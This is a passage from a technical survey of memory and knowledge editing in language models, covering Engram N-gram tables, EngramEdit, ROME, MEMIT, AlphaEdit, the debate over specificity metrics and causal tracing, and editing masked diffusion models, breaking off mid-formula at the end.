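The merged vocabulary allows about 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, far too many to give each its own row. Engram instead uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the token numbers into a row number in a smaller table. Unrelated N-grams sometimes share a row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each N-gram length, each with its own table. Two N-grams that share a row in one table will rarely do so in all the others. Engram retrieves one row from each of the 16 tables and joins them into a single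 vector, e.

Up to this point, only the tokens matter, and the same N-gram always produces the same e. The context enters through a gate, which compares e with the current hidden state h:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

Here W_K is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model multiplies e by a second learned matrix, W_V, and scales the result by α to get α W_V e. It then applies a small operation that mixes in nearby positions and adds the result to the residual stream. If the retrieved entry doesn't fit the context, α can be close to 0, so the entry has little effect.

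Cheng and colleagues put Engram into blocks 2 and 15 of a 30-block model with 27 billion parameters. In a smaller model with a single Engram layer, layer 2 was the best place for it. By then, one round of attention has given the hidden state some context for the gate, but the model hasn't yet used many layers to assemble names. In their examples, the gate is strongest at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way". However, the model computes eight gates per token, and the paper shows the ones that best match such patterns.

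A gate that is a single number can only scale the whole entry. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, point out that the entry for "the bank" may mix information about finance and rivers, and such a gate can't keep one and suppress the other. They propose a separate gate for each component of the entry. In their reproduction, Engram improved a 340-million-parameter model but made almost no difference at one billion parameters, where perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) was 15.60 with Engram and 15.57 without it. The benefit evidently depends on the model and how it is built.

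### Switching the memory off

Cheng and colleagues tested what the table contributes by setting its output to zero in the trained 27-billion-parameter model. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its original performance on factual benchmarks, with the lowest share on TriviaQA, a trivia test. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the needed information. The model was never trained to work without the table, so some of the loss may be general disruption, but the reading results suggest that this part is fairly small.

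The test shows where this model keeps many of its facts. It doesn't show that the table lets the model learn far more of them. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model of the same total size with extra experts in place of Engram:

| Benchmark | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about often obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
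| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

On the two tests of plain factual recall, the model without a table did nearly as well, so it must have stored most of the same facts in its other weights. The larger gain in reasoning fits Cheng and colleagues' explanation that the table does some of the early layers' work. The hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resemble those at about layer 12 of the comparison model.

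DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model released in September (DeepSeek, 2026), also uses Engram. It has 196 billion parameters of Engram memory in addition to the 552 billion in the rest of the model, according to vLLM's guide to running it, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, report that the memory is again in blocks 2 and 15, now with N-grams of up to four tokens. Setting the tables to zero lowered PopQA accuracy by 36.8 points from about 52%, with answers that were still well formed but factually wrong.

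Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that the tables matter most for rare names, which the rest of the model has had little chance to learn. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one of the gates in block 2 is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 PopQA questions, very common two-token sequences made up 32% of two-token lookups in block 2 but only 3.8% of their estimated importance, which combines gate strength with entry size. When Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter.

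The same table entry can also be important in one sentence and almost unused in another. In block 15, the gate energy (the sum of the squared gates) for an entry retrieved by "a good" was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

Other recent models use tokens as an index in different ways. Google's Gemma 3n has additional embeddings in each layer, and an architecture called STEM retrieves vectors for single tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a gated N-gram table, much like Engram's, in its second block. LongCat-Flash-Lite, from the Chinese company Meituan, adds N-gram information to the input embeddings, before the first block. Because the row numbers in all such tables depend only on the text, the computer can fetch rows before the model needs them. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, another guide to running that model, describes how to leave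 the whole table on a disk.

### Why rewording is a problem for a table

Changing one row of a table may not correct a fact for every phrasing, because the table is indexed by wording, not by fact. Suppose Alex has moved to a new employer, and each word is again one token. In "The employer of Alex is", the N-grams that end at "Alex" are "of Alex", "employer of Alex" and "The employer of Alex". In "Who employs Alex?", they are "employs Alex" and "Who employs Alex". The two prompts share none of these entries, so editing the entries for the first prompt has no effect at "Alex" in the second.

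Longer names cause less trouble because an N-gram can lie entirely within the name. "Danielle Darrieux" is the same sequence in any sentence. But it also appears in questions about her films, so changing its entry may affect the answers to those too. Entries for short sequences apply to more rewordings of a fact, but also to more unrelated text.

### How EngramEdit changes a fact

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that handles many wordings of a prompt at once. It first asks the model for four rewordings of the prompt, preferably with different words just before the subject. To find a target vector, it adds the same vector δ to the memory's output at the subject's last token in every wording, and adjusts δ by gradient descent until the model predicts the new answer. The weights stay fixed during this search, and a penalty discourages large changes and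 changes to the model's general description of the subject.

The next step spreads δ over the table. EngramEdit builds a matrix A with one row for each wording and one column for each N-gram. An element of A is 1 if that wording uses that N-gram and 0 otherwise. Let U contain the unknown changes to the entries, one per row, and let B contain the target change for each wording. EngramEdit chooses U to minimize

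‖AU − B‖² + Σ λ_j ‖u_j‖²

where u_j is the change to entry j. The first term is small when the changes in each wording add up to its target. The second makes changes costly, and λ_j is larger for short or frequent N-grams, which unrelated text is more likely to use. Setting the derivative of this sum to zero gives the minimum in closed form:

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹ AᵀB

with the penalties λ_j on the diagonal of Λ. For the Alex example, the table below applies Cai and colleagues' penalty settings, assuming that none of the N-grams occurs in the text they use to measure frequency. The second case adds the wording "The boss of Alex is", with the same target.

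| Entry | Penalty λ_j | Share of the target, one wording | Share of the target, two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| of Alex | 0.41 | 8% | 15% |
| employer of Alex | 0.11 | 31% | 29% |
| The employer of Alex | 0.06 | 57% | 53% |

EngramEdit makes most of the change in the entry for the longest sequence, because that sequence is the least likely to appear elsewhere. When a second wording also uses "of Alex", changing the entry for "of Alex" helps both wordings, so that entry's share of the change rises. A third wording that shared only "of Alex" would still receive just 15% of the change, so EngramEdit needs varied rewordings in advance.

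Cai and colleagues tested the method only on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in N-gram embeddings. This model averages its entries without a gate, so changes simply add up. In DeepSeek's Engram, changing an entry also changes its gate. Cai and colleagues derive an approximate version for that case but don't test it. They store each change separately under its exact N-gram instead of overwriting the hashed rows, so an edit can't affect unrelated N-grams that share a row.

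### What the edits achieved

CounterFact, one of the two main tests, replaces true facts with false ones, for example by changing Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. ZsRE, the other, uses questions with true answers. Efficacy measures success on the edited prompt, generalization measures success on rewordings that the method hasn't used, and specificity measures performance on unrelated questions. The scores below are percentages after 2,000 edits. MoEEdit changes the experts' feed-forward output matrices, UnKE adjusts the experts in one layer more broadly, and table fine-tuning directly trains the N-gram entries of the original prompt.

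| Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE generalization | ZsRE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| UnKE | 84.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 49.9 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 44.4 |
| Table fine-tuning | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
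| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

EngramEdit's main advantage on CounterFact is generalization, and much of that advantage comes from the rewordings. Table fine-tuning's generalization rose from 59.1% to 90.7% when it received the same four rewordings, while EngramEdit's was 75.0% without them. MoEEdit became worse with the rewordings, perhaps because they don't suit how it computes updates.

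Removing the penalty on frequently used entries lowered CounterFact specificity only from 85.2% to 84.7%. Allowing changes to single-token entries, which the method normally leaves unchanged, lowered it to 74.6%. Most of the protection for unrelated facts seems to come from choosing longer sequences.

EngramEdit's ZsRE specificity is below that of the unedited model, while UnKE and MoEEdit are above it. This score counts right answers to unrelated questions, so a method can raise it by correcting old mistakes. In another run, Cai and colleagues counted corrected answers and newly wrong answers separately. EngramEdit turned wrong answers into right ones in 0.9% of cases, compared with 5.1% for MoEEdit and 11.3% for UnKE. It also turned right answers into wrong ones in 5.3% of cases, compared with 2.3% for MoEEdit and 3.0% for UnKE. The scoring therefore explains only part of the gap, because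 EngramEdit also damaged more existing knowledge on these questions.

Cai and colleagues also checked that the model uses the changed entries. Turning off the changes for one fact, fewer than five entries on average, made 5,228 of 5,850 successful prompts fail, while turning off the same number of other changes made none fail. The failures on new wordings also fit the account of the index. Only about 2% of the unseen rewordings used none of the entries changed for their fact, but these accounted for half of all generalization failures. After 5,000 edits, 48 of the 49 failures on the edited prompts involved facts that shared an entry with another edited fact, and the two edits may have required incompatible changes.

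Using an edited fact as one step of a longer question was harder. On two-step questions, EngramEdit's accuracy was 9.5% when the model answered directly and 36.9% when it reasoned in writing first. The best other method reached 12.6% with written reasoning. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing out a step produces the N-grams that retrieve the next edited fact. This resembles the mechanism in Ravfogel and colleagues' proof, where a written intermediate answer gives the model a new embedding to look up. Written reasoning helps only if the model's wording matches an entry that the edit has changed. On four-step questions, accuracy with written reasoning fell to 15.1%.

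## Editing a fact in a feed-forward layer

Causal tracing suggested that feed-forward layers in the middle of GPT-2 XL retrieve facts at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues tested this by editing the weights of one such layer to change a fact, for example so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the layer's output matrix W_out, written here as W. The neuron activations k = g(W_in x) are the key, and the layer's output v = Wk is the value. An edit changes W so that the subject's key produces a new value.

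### Choosing a key and a value

The key has to represent the subject in any sentence. Earlier words influence the activations at the subject's last token, so ROME averages these activations over N short texts that end with the subject:

k_* = (1/N) Σ k(x_j + s)

Here s is the subject and x_j is one of 50 random beginnings, 2 to 10 tokens long, that the model generates. Words after the subject don't affect the key, so "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" have the same key at "Needle". This helps the edit carry over to new wordings, but it also means the edit changes the layer's output when someone asks about the architect.

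ROME finds the value by gradient descent. It replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a vector z, leaves all the weights fixed, and adjusts z to minimize

L(z) = (1/N) Σ −log P_z(o* | x_j + p) + D_KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′))

P_z stands for the model's predictions with z in place, o* for the new answer, "Paris", and p for the prompt. The first term rewards vectors that make "Paris" probable. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it compares the model's predictions for the prompt p′, "Space Needle is a", before and after the replacement, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. The best z becomes the new value, v_*.

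The search can return any vector that the later layers turn into "Paris", regardless of what the layer stored before. A successful edit therefore does not by itself prove that the layer had stored the fact.

### The rank-one update

Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values. ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that solves

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk_* = v_*

The new association has to hold exactly, and the old ones should change as little as possible. The derivation assumes that the original W minimizes the same sum without the constraint, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Training doesn't minimize this sum, but the assumption holds if V contains the layer's current outputs, because then WK = V.

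To include the constraint, one adds a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and sets the derivative of

½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk_* − v_*)

with respect to Ŵ to zero. This gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk_*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W and writing C for KKᵀ leaves

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk_*ᵀ

C is symmetric, so multiplying by its inverse produces the update formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k_*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k_* and using Ŵk_* = v_* then determines Λ:

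Λ = (v_* − Wk_*) / (k_*ᵀC⁻¹k_*)

The change to W is rank-one, meaning that it is a column vector times a row vector. The column Λ points from the old value to the new one, and the row (C⁻¹k_*)ᵀ determines which inputs trigger the change. In GPT-2 XL, W has about 10 million entries (1,600 × 6,400). The edit can alter all of them, but the 8,000 numbers in the column and row specify it.

### Why other inputs change little

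The formula also gives the effect on any other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + a(k) · (v_* − Wk_*), where a(k) = (k_*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k_*ᵀC⁻¹k_*)

The edit adds the same vector to the layer's output for every input, scaled by a factor a(k) that depends on the input's key k. The factor is 1 for the subject's key and 0 for a key perpendicular to C⁻¹k_*. The edit therefore affects an input to the extent that its key resembles the subject's key, where resemblance is measured by an inner product weighted by C⁻¹.

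C is the uncentred covariance of the layer's keys, up to a constant that cancels in the update. The full set of keys is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. If keys are often large in some direction, C is large in that direction and C⁻¹ is small, so the edit has little effect on a key that resembles the subject's key only in that direction.

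Suppose keys have only two coordinates. The first is active in nearly all text and the second is rare, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The subject's key is (1, 1):

| Other key | Share of the change, using C | Share if C were the identity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1% | 50% |
| (1, 0.2) | 21% | 60% |
| (0, 1) | 99% | 50% |

An ordinary input, (1, 0), shares half of the subject's features but receives only 1% of the change. However, an input with the subject's rare feature, (0, 1), receives almost all of it.

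Editing some subjects also adds more error on the old keys than editing others. The squared error on those keys rises by ‖v_* − Wk_*‖² / (k_*ᵀC⁻¹k_*), which in the example is about 0.99 times the squared length of the change. A change of the same length for the key (1, 0) would raise it by 100 times the squared length, because so much text uses that direction. Using C limits the error on the old keys only on average, so the output for a particular subject with a similar key can still change a great deal.

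### Measuring the result

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test edits that insert statements to which the model initially assigns a low probability. Each of its 21,919 false statements typically comes with two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

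The scores compare the probabilities of the new and old answers. Efficacy is the share of edited prompts for which the new answer is more probable, and generalization is the same share for reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of neighbouring prompts for which the old answer is still more probable. Further measures check whether the model's text becomes repetitive and whether its longer passages fit the new fact. ZsRE, the older test, counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the top prediction, but it measures specificity on randomly chosen questions. Meng and colleagues found this measure insensitive, since damage is most likely near the edited subject.

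The original comparison made one edit at a time in GPT-2 XL and tested 7,500 records:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a trained editing network | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

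All four methods could make the model repeat the new answer, but only ROME did well on both of the other scores. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as working with "a fellow physician", but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 inserted facts. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose text from limited fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

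The edits work in only one direction. Changing the answer to "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", because the second prompt has a different subject and therefore a different key.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME was designed to test a hypothesis about storage, and repeated use damages the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 10,000 ZsRE edits made one after another in GPT-J. ROME's efficacy was 21.0%, and the share of unrelated questions the model answered correctly fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. The paper introduced MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once.

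MEMIT drops the exact constraint. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT includes it in the sum of squared errors. With the new keys in the columns of K_1 and the missing parts of their values in R, the solution is

Δ = R K_1ᵀ (C_0 + K_1K_1ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to W, and C_0 is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, where λ is typically 15,000. Unlike in ROME, λ does not cancel. For a single new key k, the layer's output changes by only c/(1 + c) of the requested amount, where c = kᵀC_0⁻¹k. If C_0 is the matrix from the two-coordinate example, the key (1, 1) gets 50% of its requested change. Reducing λ tenfold would raise this to 91%, but would also reduce the penalty for changing the old keys' outputs tenfold.

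MEMIT also spreads its edits across several layers. Causal tracing in GPT-J pointed to feed-forward layers 3 to 8 as important, so MEMIT edits all six. For each fact, it first finds the change to the hidden state after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits the layers in ascending order. The edit to layer 3 is calculated to supply a sixth of this change, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, with layer 8 supplying the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each edit, because an edit in layer 3 changes the keys of layers 4 to 8 and may alter what they add. Each matrix changes less than it would if only one layer were edited, and earlier work had found that smaller weight changes do less damage.

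After MEMIT inserted 10,000 ZsRE facts into GPT-J in one batch, efficacy was 96.7%, generalization was 89.7%, and accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, almost the same as before the edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time. Specificity declined steadily as the edits accumulated, although the model forgot only a little over a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME.

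MEMIT has particular difficulty editing several facts about one subject. The key depends only on the subject and what precedes it, so two facts about the Jeep Commander have the same key, and W can return only one value for it. The least-squares solution adds both changes at half strength or less. *EAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about different subjects with similar keys. Each fact receives a weighted mixture of the changes requested for all the facts in the batch, with weights that depend on the keys. The mixture does little harm if facts with similar keys need similar changes, but otherwise the edits distort one another.

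Dai and colleagues also applied a stricter test that required the model to generate the new answer, not just prefer it to the old one. With MEMIT on Llama-2-7b, accuracy fell from 98.5% after 200 edits to 86.8% after 1,000. Putting five tokens of other text before the prompt lowered the 200-edit figure to 84.2%, and 50 tokens lowered it to 77.4%. With five tokens added, the model produced the new answer in 46% of cases for the ten facts whose keys and requested changes matched worst, and in 94% for the ten that matched best.

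### AlphaEdit: changing only unused directions

MEMIT trades new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade by confining the change to directions that the old keys don't use. If a matrix P removes every component that lies along the preserved keys K_0, then PK_0 = 0, and

(W + ΔP)K_0 = WK_0

whatever Δ is. The directions that P keeps form the null space of the preserved keys.

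To build P, AlphaEdit collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computes the eigenvectors of K_0K_0ᵀ. An eigenvalue measures how much the keys vary along its eigenvector. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues up to 0.01, places them in the columns of Û, and sets P = ÛÛᵀ. The update is then

R K_1ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K_1K_1ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which also need protection, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes.

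For example, suppose the preserved keys use only the first two of three coordinates, and a new subject has the key (2, 1, 0.5). The edit can use only the 0.5. With no earlier edits, the formula produces p/(1 + p) of the requested change, where p is the squared length of Pk. Here p is 0.25, so the edit makes 20% of the change. If the third coordinate were 3, it would make 90%. AlphaEdit therefore depends on each new subject's key having a large enough component in directions that 100,000 other facts barely use. It does not guarantee that facts outside the sample are preserved, and because of the cutoff, even the sampled facts can change a little.

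Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and found that AlphaEdit did far better than ROME or MEMIT. Two studies from early 2026 repeated the comparison under different conditions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, made 1,000 edits, one at a time for ROME and in batches of 100 for the other methods. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, inserted 2,000 facts in a single batch.

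| Test on Llama 3 | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 edits in sequence | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| 1,000 edits, mostly in batches of 100 | ROME | 75.1 | 70.6 | 45.2 |
| | MEMIT | 94.3 | 90.3 | 70.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 91.8 | 77.2 |
| 2,000 edits in one batch | MEMIT | 97.4 | 80.3 | 87.7 |
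| | AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |

CounterFact compares only two answers, so a model that produced nonsense would score around 50% on all three measures. ROME's and MEMIT's scores in the first test are therefore worse than they look. On ZsRE, which requires the right tokens, ROME's efficacy was 2.0% after 2,000 sequential edits. The collapse also depends on the model, since MEMIT's efficacy in GPT-J was still 98.6% under the same conditions.

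AlphaEdit's advantage shrinks as the edits are grouped into fewer, larger batches, and MEMIT does slightly better when there is only one batch. This suggests that AlphaEdit mainly prevents damage from accumulating over many updates. The three studies also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

### Doubts about specificity

Liu, Xu and colleagues question whether the usual specificity scores detect damage at all. They varied MEMIT's λ, which controls how strongly the method protects old keys, over four orders of magnitude. They then compared the usual CounterFact score with a simpler one, the share of unrelated prompts for which the model's most probable next token was the same before and after the edits:

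| λ | Usual specificity | Same top token |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 |

The usual score changes by less than three points, while the top token changes for 5% to 26% of prompts. At the typical setting of 15,000, the top token changes for nearly a quarter of prompts, so the usual score alone understates how much the edits affect other facts.

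The usual score is insensitive because it counts a change only if the model comes to prefer one particular wrong answer. If the edit replaces "Boeing" with "Paris" for one subject, a neighbouring prompt still passes when "Boeing" is no longer its top prediction, as long as "Boeing" remains more probable than "Paris".

ZsRE has a different weakness, since it compares the model with reference answers that the model may never have given. A second language model judged the unedited Llama 3's replies to a sample of 2,000 ZsRE questions and found that only about a third agreed with the reference answer. On the other questions, Llama 3 still predicted 37.6% of the reference answer's tokens correctly when given the preceding ones. For example, "Institute of Technology" is a good guess after "Massachusetts", whatever the question was.

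The choice of specificity measure can reverse the ranking of two editing methods. After 2,000 ZsRE edits in one batch, AlphaEdit scored 45.3 on the usual specificity measure and MEMIT scored 43.3, both above the unedited model's 38.6. But the top token stayed the same for only 32.6% of unrelated questions with AlphaEdit, compared with 46.0% with MEMIT. Across ten editing methods, rankings based on the usual specificity measures were almost uncorrelated between the two datasets (an average rank correlation of 0.10), while rankings based on changed predictions were strongly correlated (0.82).

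However, a changed top token doesn't always mean that the model has lost knowledge. An edited model may begin its answer with a name where it used to begin with "The", and thousands of short ZsRE answers could well teach it to do so. That would also explain why edited models score higher than the unedited one on the reference answers. The new measure covers only the first token after the question, so it can't distinguish a change in how the model phrases its answer from a change in what it believes. It still shows that the standard scores miss large changes in behaviour.

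*Beyond Local Edits* looks for hidden changes closer to the edited fact. Liu, Chen and colleagues add random noise to the input embeddings of the edited prompt and compare the last hidden state before and after editing. In Llama 3, the average cosine similarity (×100) was 83.3 with AlphaEdit and 83.7 with MEMIT, although AlphaEdit scored seven points higher on the usual specificity measure. In GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit did better on both measures. The noisy inputs don't correspond to actual text, so these figures are weaker evidence of harm than changed answers to real questions would be.

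### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues treated ROME's success as support for causal tracing. They tried ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL and at several token positions. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, close to where the average feed-forward effect peaked in tracing. However, these averages could agree even if tracing a particular fact revealed nothing about where to edit it.

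Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They chose 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect as the fraction of the lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring feed-forward outputs. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer and calculated

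rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

The strength of a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 had a correlation of −0.13 with how easy the fact was to edit there, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. It should have been positive if facts are best edited where they are stored. Many facts had their tracing peak outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet the edits worked.

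Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score across all tested layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. The layer alone therefore predicts an edit's success almost as well as the layer and the fact's tracing effect combined.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Tracing effects for single prompts are also noisy, which would weaken a real correlation. But Hase and colleagues found much the same on four other editing tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. They tested these with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The layer explained 58.5%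 of the variance on average, which left far more to explain than before, but the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing results were most clearly related to editing success when the editing task was made as similar to tracing as possible, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer despite it. Even then, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than editing the layer that tracing identified.

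Hase and colleagues offer two explanations under which the tracing results would still hold. One is that tracing identifies which states carry a fact while the model is answering, whereas editing depends on where a change to the weights can produce a different answer. Knowing where the fact is carried doesn't show where such a change is easiest to make.

An edit can also override a fact without changing the place where it is stored. A strong enough vector from one layer can outweigh what the other layers add to the residual stream. ROME is well suited to this because it finds its value vector by optimizing the final answer through all the remaining layers. It will therefore tend to succeed at any layer whose output can still influence the answer, whether or not that layer helped to recall the old answer.

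Hase and colleagues question this account because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, so it should matter where a vector enters the stream. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact, citing evidence that layers can be reordered with little effect. The two positions are compatible if nearby layers are roughly interchangeable and distant ones are not, but neither paper tests this.

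If an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Tracing still helped point researchers to the last subject token and to feed-forward layers, where ROME works better on average than elsewhere. But in these experiments, tracing was close to useless for choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact.

### The same question in masked diffusion models

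*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, June 2026) revisits the question by comparing two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with the left-to-right models Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, and every position can attend to the whole text. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, while Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights.

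Park and Jo used MEMIT on each group of four neighbouring layers in turn and compared the average efficacy of the edits with the average tracing effect in the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect drops after the early and middle layers, but edits continue to work well much deeper in the network.

Poor tracing doesn't explain the low figure for Dream. Two other methods of locating facts, one using derivatives and one setting feed-forward outputs to zero, each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with causal tracing in that model. The three methods agree about where Dream recalls facts, but Dream can still be edited in many other places, as the override account predicts.

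The correlation of 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues either. They asked whether differences between facts at a given layer predict editing success, whereas Park and Jo compared layers after averaging over facts, as Meng and colleagues had done. Neighbouring groups also share three of their four layers, so both curves are smooth, and two smooth curves that peak in the same region will easily have a high rank correlation. Park and Jo also show that even the agreement between averages depends on the model, so someone who had tested only LLaDA would have concluded that tracing finds the best layers to edit.

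The token position with the strongest tracing effects can also differ from the best position for editing. In DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects were strongest at the first subject token, but edits had an efficacy of 62% there and 91% at the last subject token. For their main experiments, Park and Jo therefore tried out different layers and chose layers 1 to 4 for Llama 3, 7 to 10 for Qwen2.5, and 4 to 7 for both LLaDA and Dream.

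A good location was still not enough when the new answer had several tokens. The table gives efficacy in per cent for 200 facts at each length:

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

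The problem lay in the value, which MEMIT had optimized for an answer whose positions were all masked. A diffusion model fills in some tokens before others, so it must also predict the remaining tokens from a partly filled answer, an input that the optimization had not covered. When Park and Jo revealed one correct token to LLaDA, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% to 53% of the cases that had been entirely right before. Their correction also optimizes the value for partly filled answers and leaves the layers and the update formula unchanged. The same correction raised AlphaEdit's efficacy on four-token answers in LLaDA from 34% to 91%. The problem barely shows up on CounterFact because almost all of its answers are a single token.

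## Editing the output projection

Unlike a feed-forward edit, an edit to the output projection W_U acts after the last layer, so a short formula gives its exact effect on the logits.

### Changing one token's output vector

The simplest edit adds a vector Δu to the output vector w_t of a single token. If h is the last hidden state after normalization, the token's logit becomes

(w_t + Δu) · h = z_t + Δu · h

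No other logit changes. Writing c for Δu · h, the token's probability goes from p to

p′ = p eᶜ / (1 − p + p eᶜ)

and the probabilities of all other tokens are divided by the same number, 1 − p + p eᶜ. The edit therefore can't reorder the other tokens. If c is 3, which multiplies the exponential of the logit by about 20, a token with a probability of 0.1% rises to about 2%, while a token at 50% can only rise to 95%.

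Adding a vector Δu to a token's output vector changes the token's logit by Δu · h, where h is the hidden state, so the change can differ between contexts. For example, if two contexts produce the hidden states (1, 2) and (1, −2), the edit Δu = (0, 1) raises the logit by 2 in the first context and lowers it by 2 in the second. The edit Δu = (1, 0) raises the logit by 1 in both contexts, because the first coordinate of both states is 1. Adding a constant to the logit changes it by the same amount in every context.

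### Making a token up to 20 times as likely

Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, used single-token edits to test whether the logarithm of a token's average probability is roughly a linear function of its output vector. They ran a model on 8,192 Wikipedia passages and averaged its predictions over all positions, which gives an average probability α_t for each token. They then fitted a linear regression across the vocabulary:

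−log α_t ≈ A · w_t + B

The vector A and the number B are the same for all tokens. To multiply one token's average probability by r, the edit has to lower A · w_t by log r. Many different changes would do this. Cho and colleagues give each coordinate i a share Ω_i of the work, with shares that add up to 1, and set

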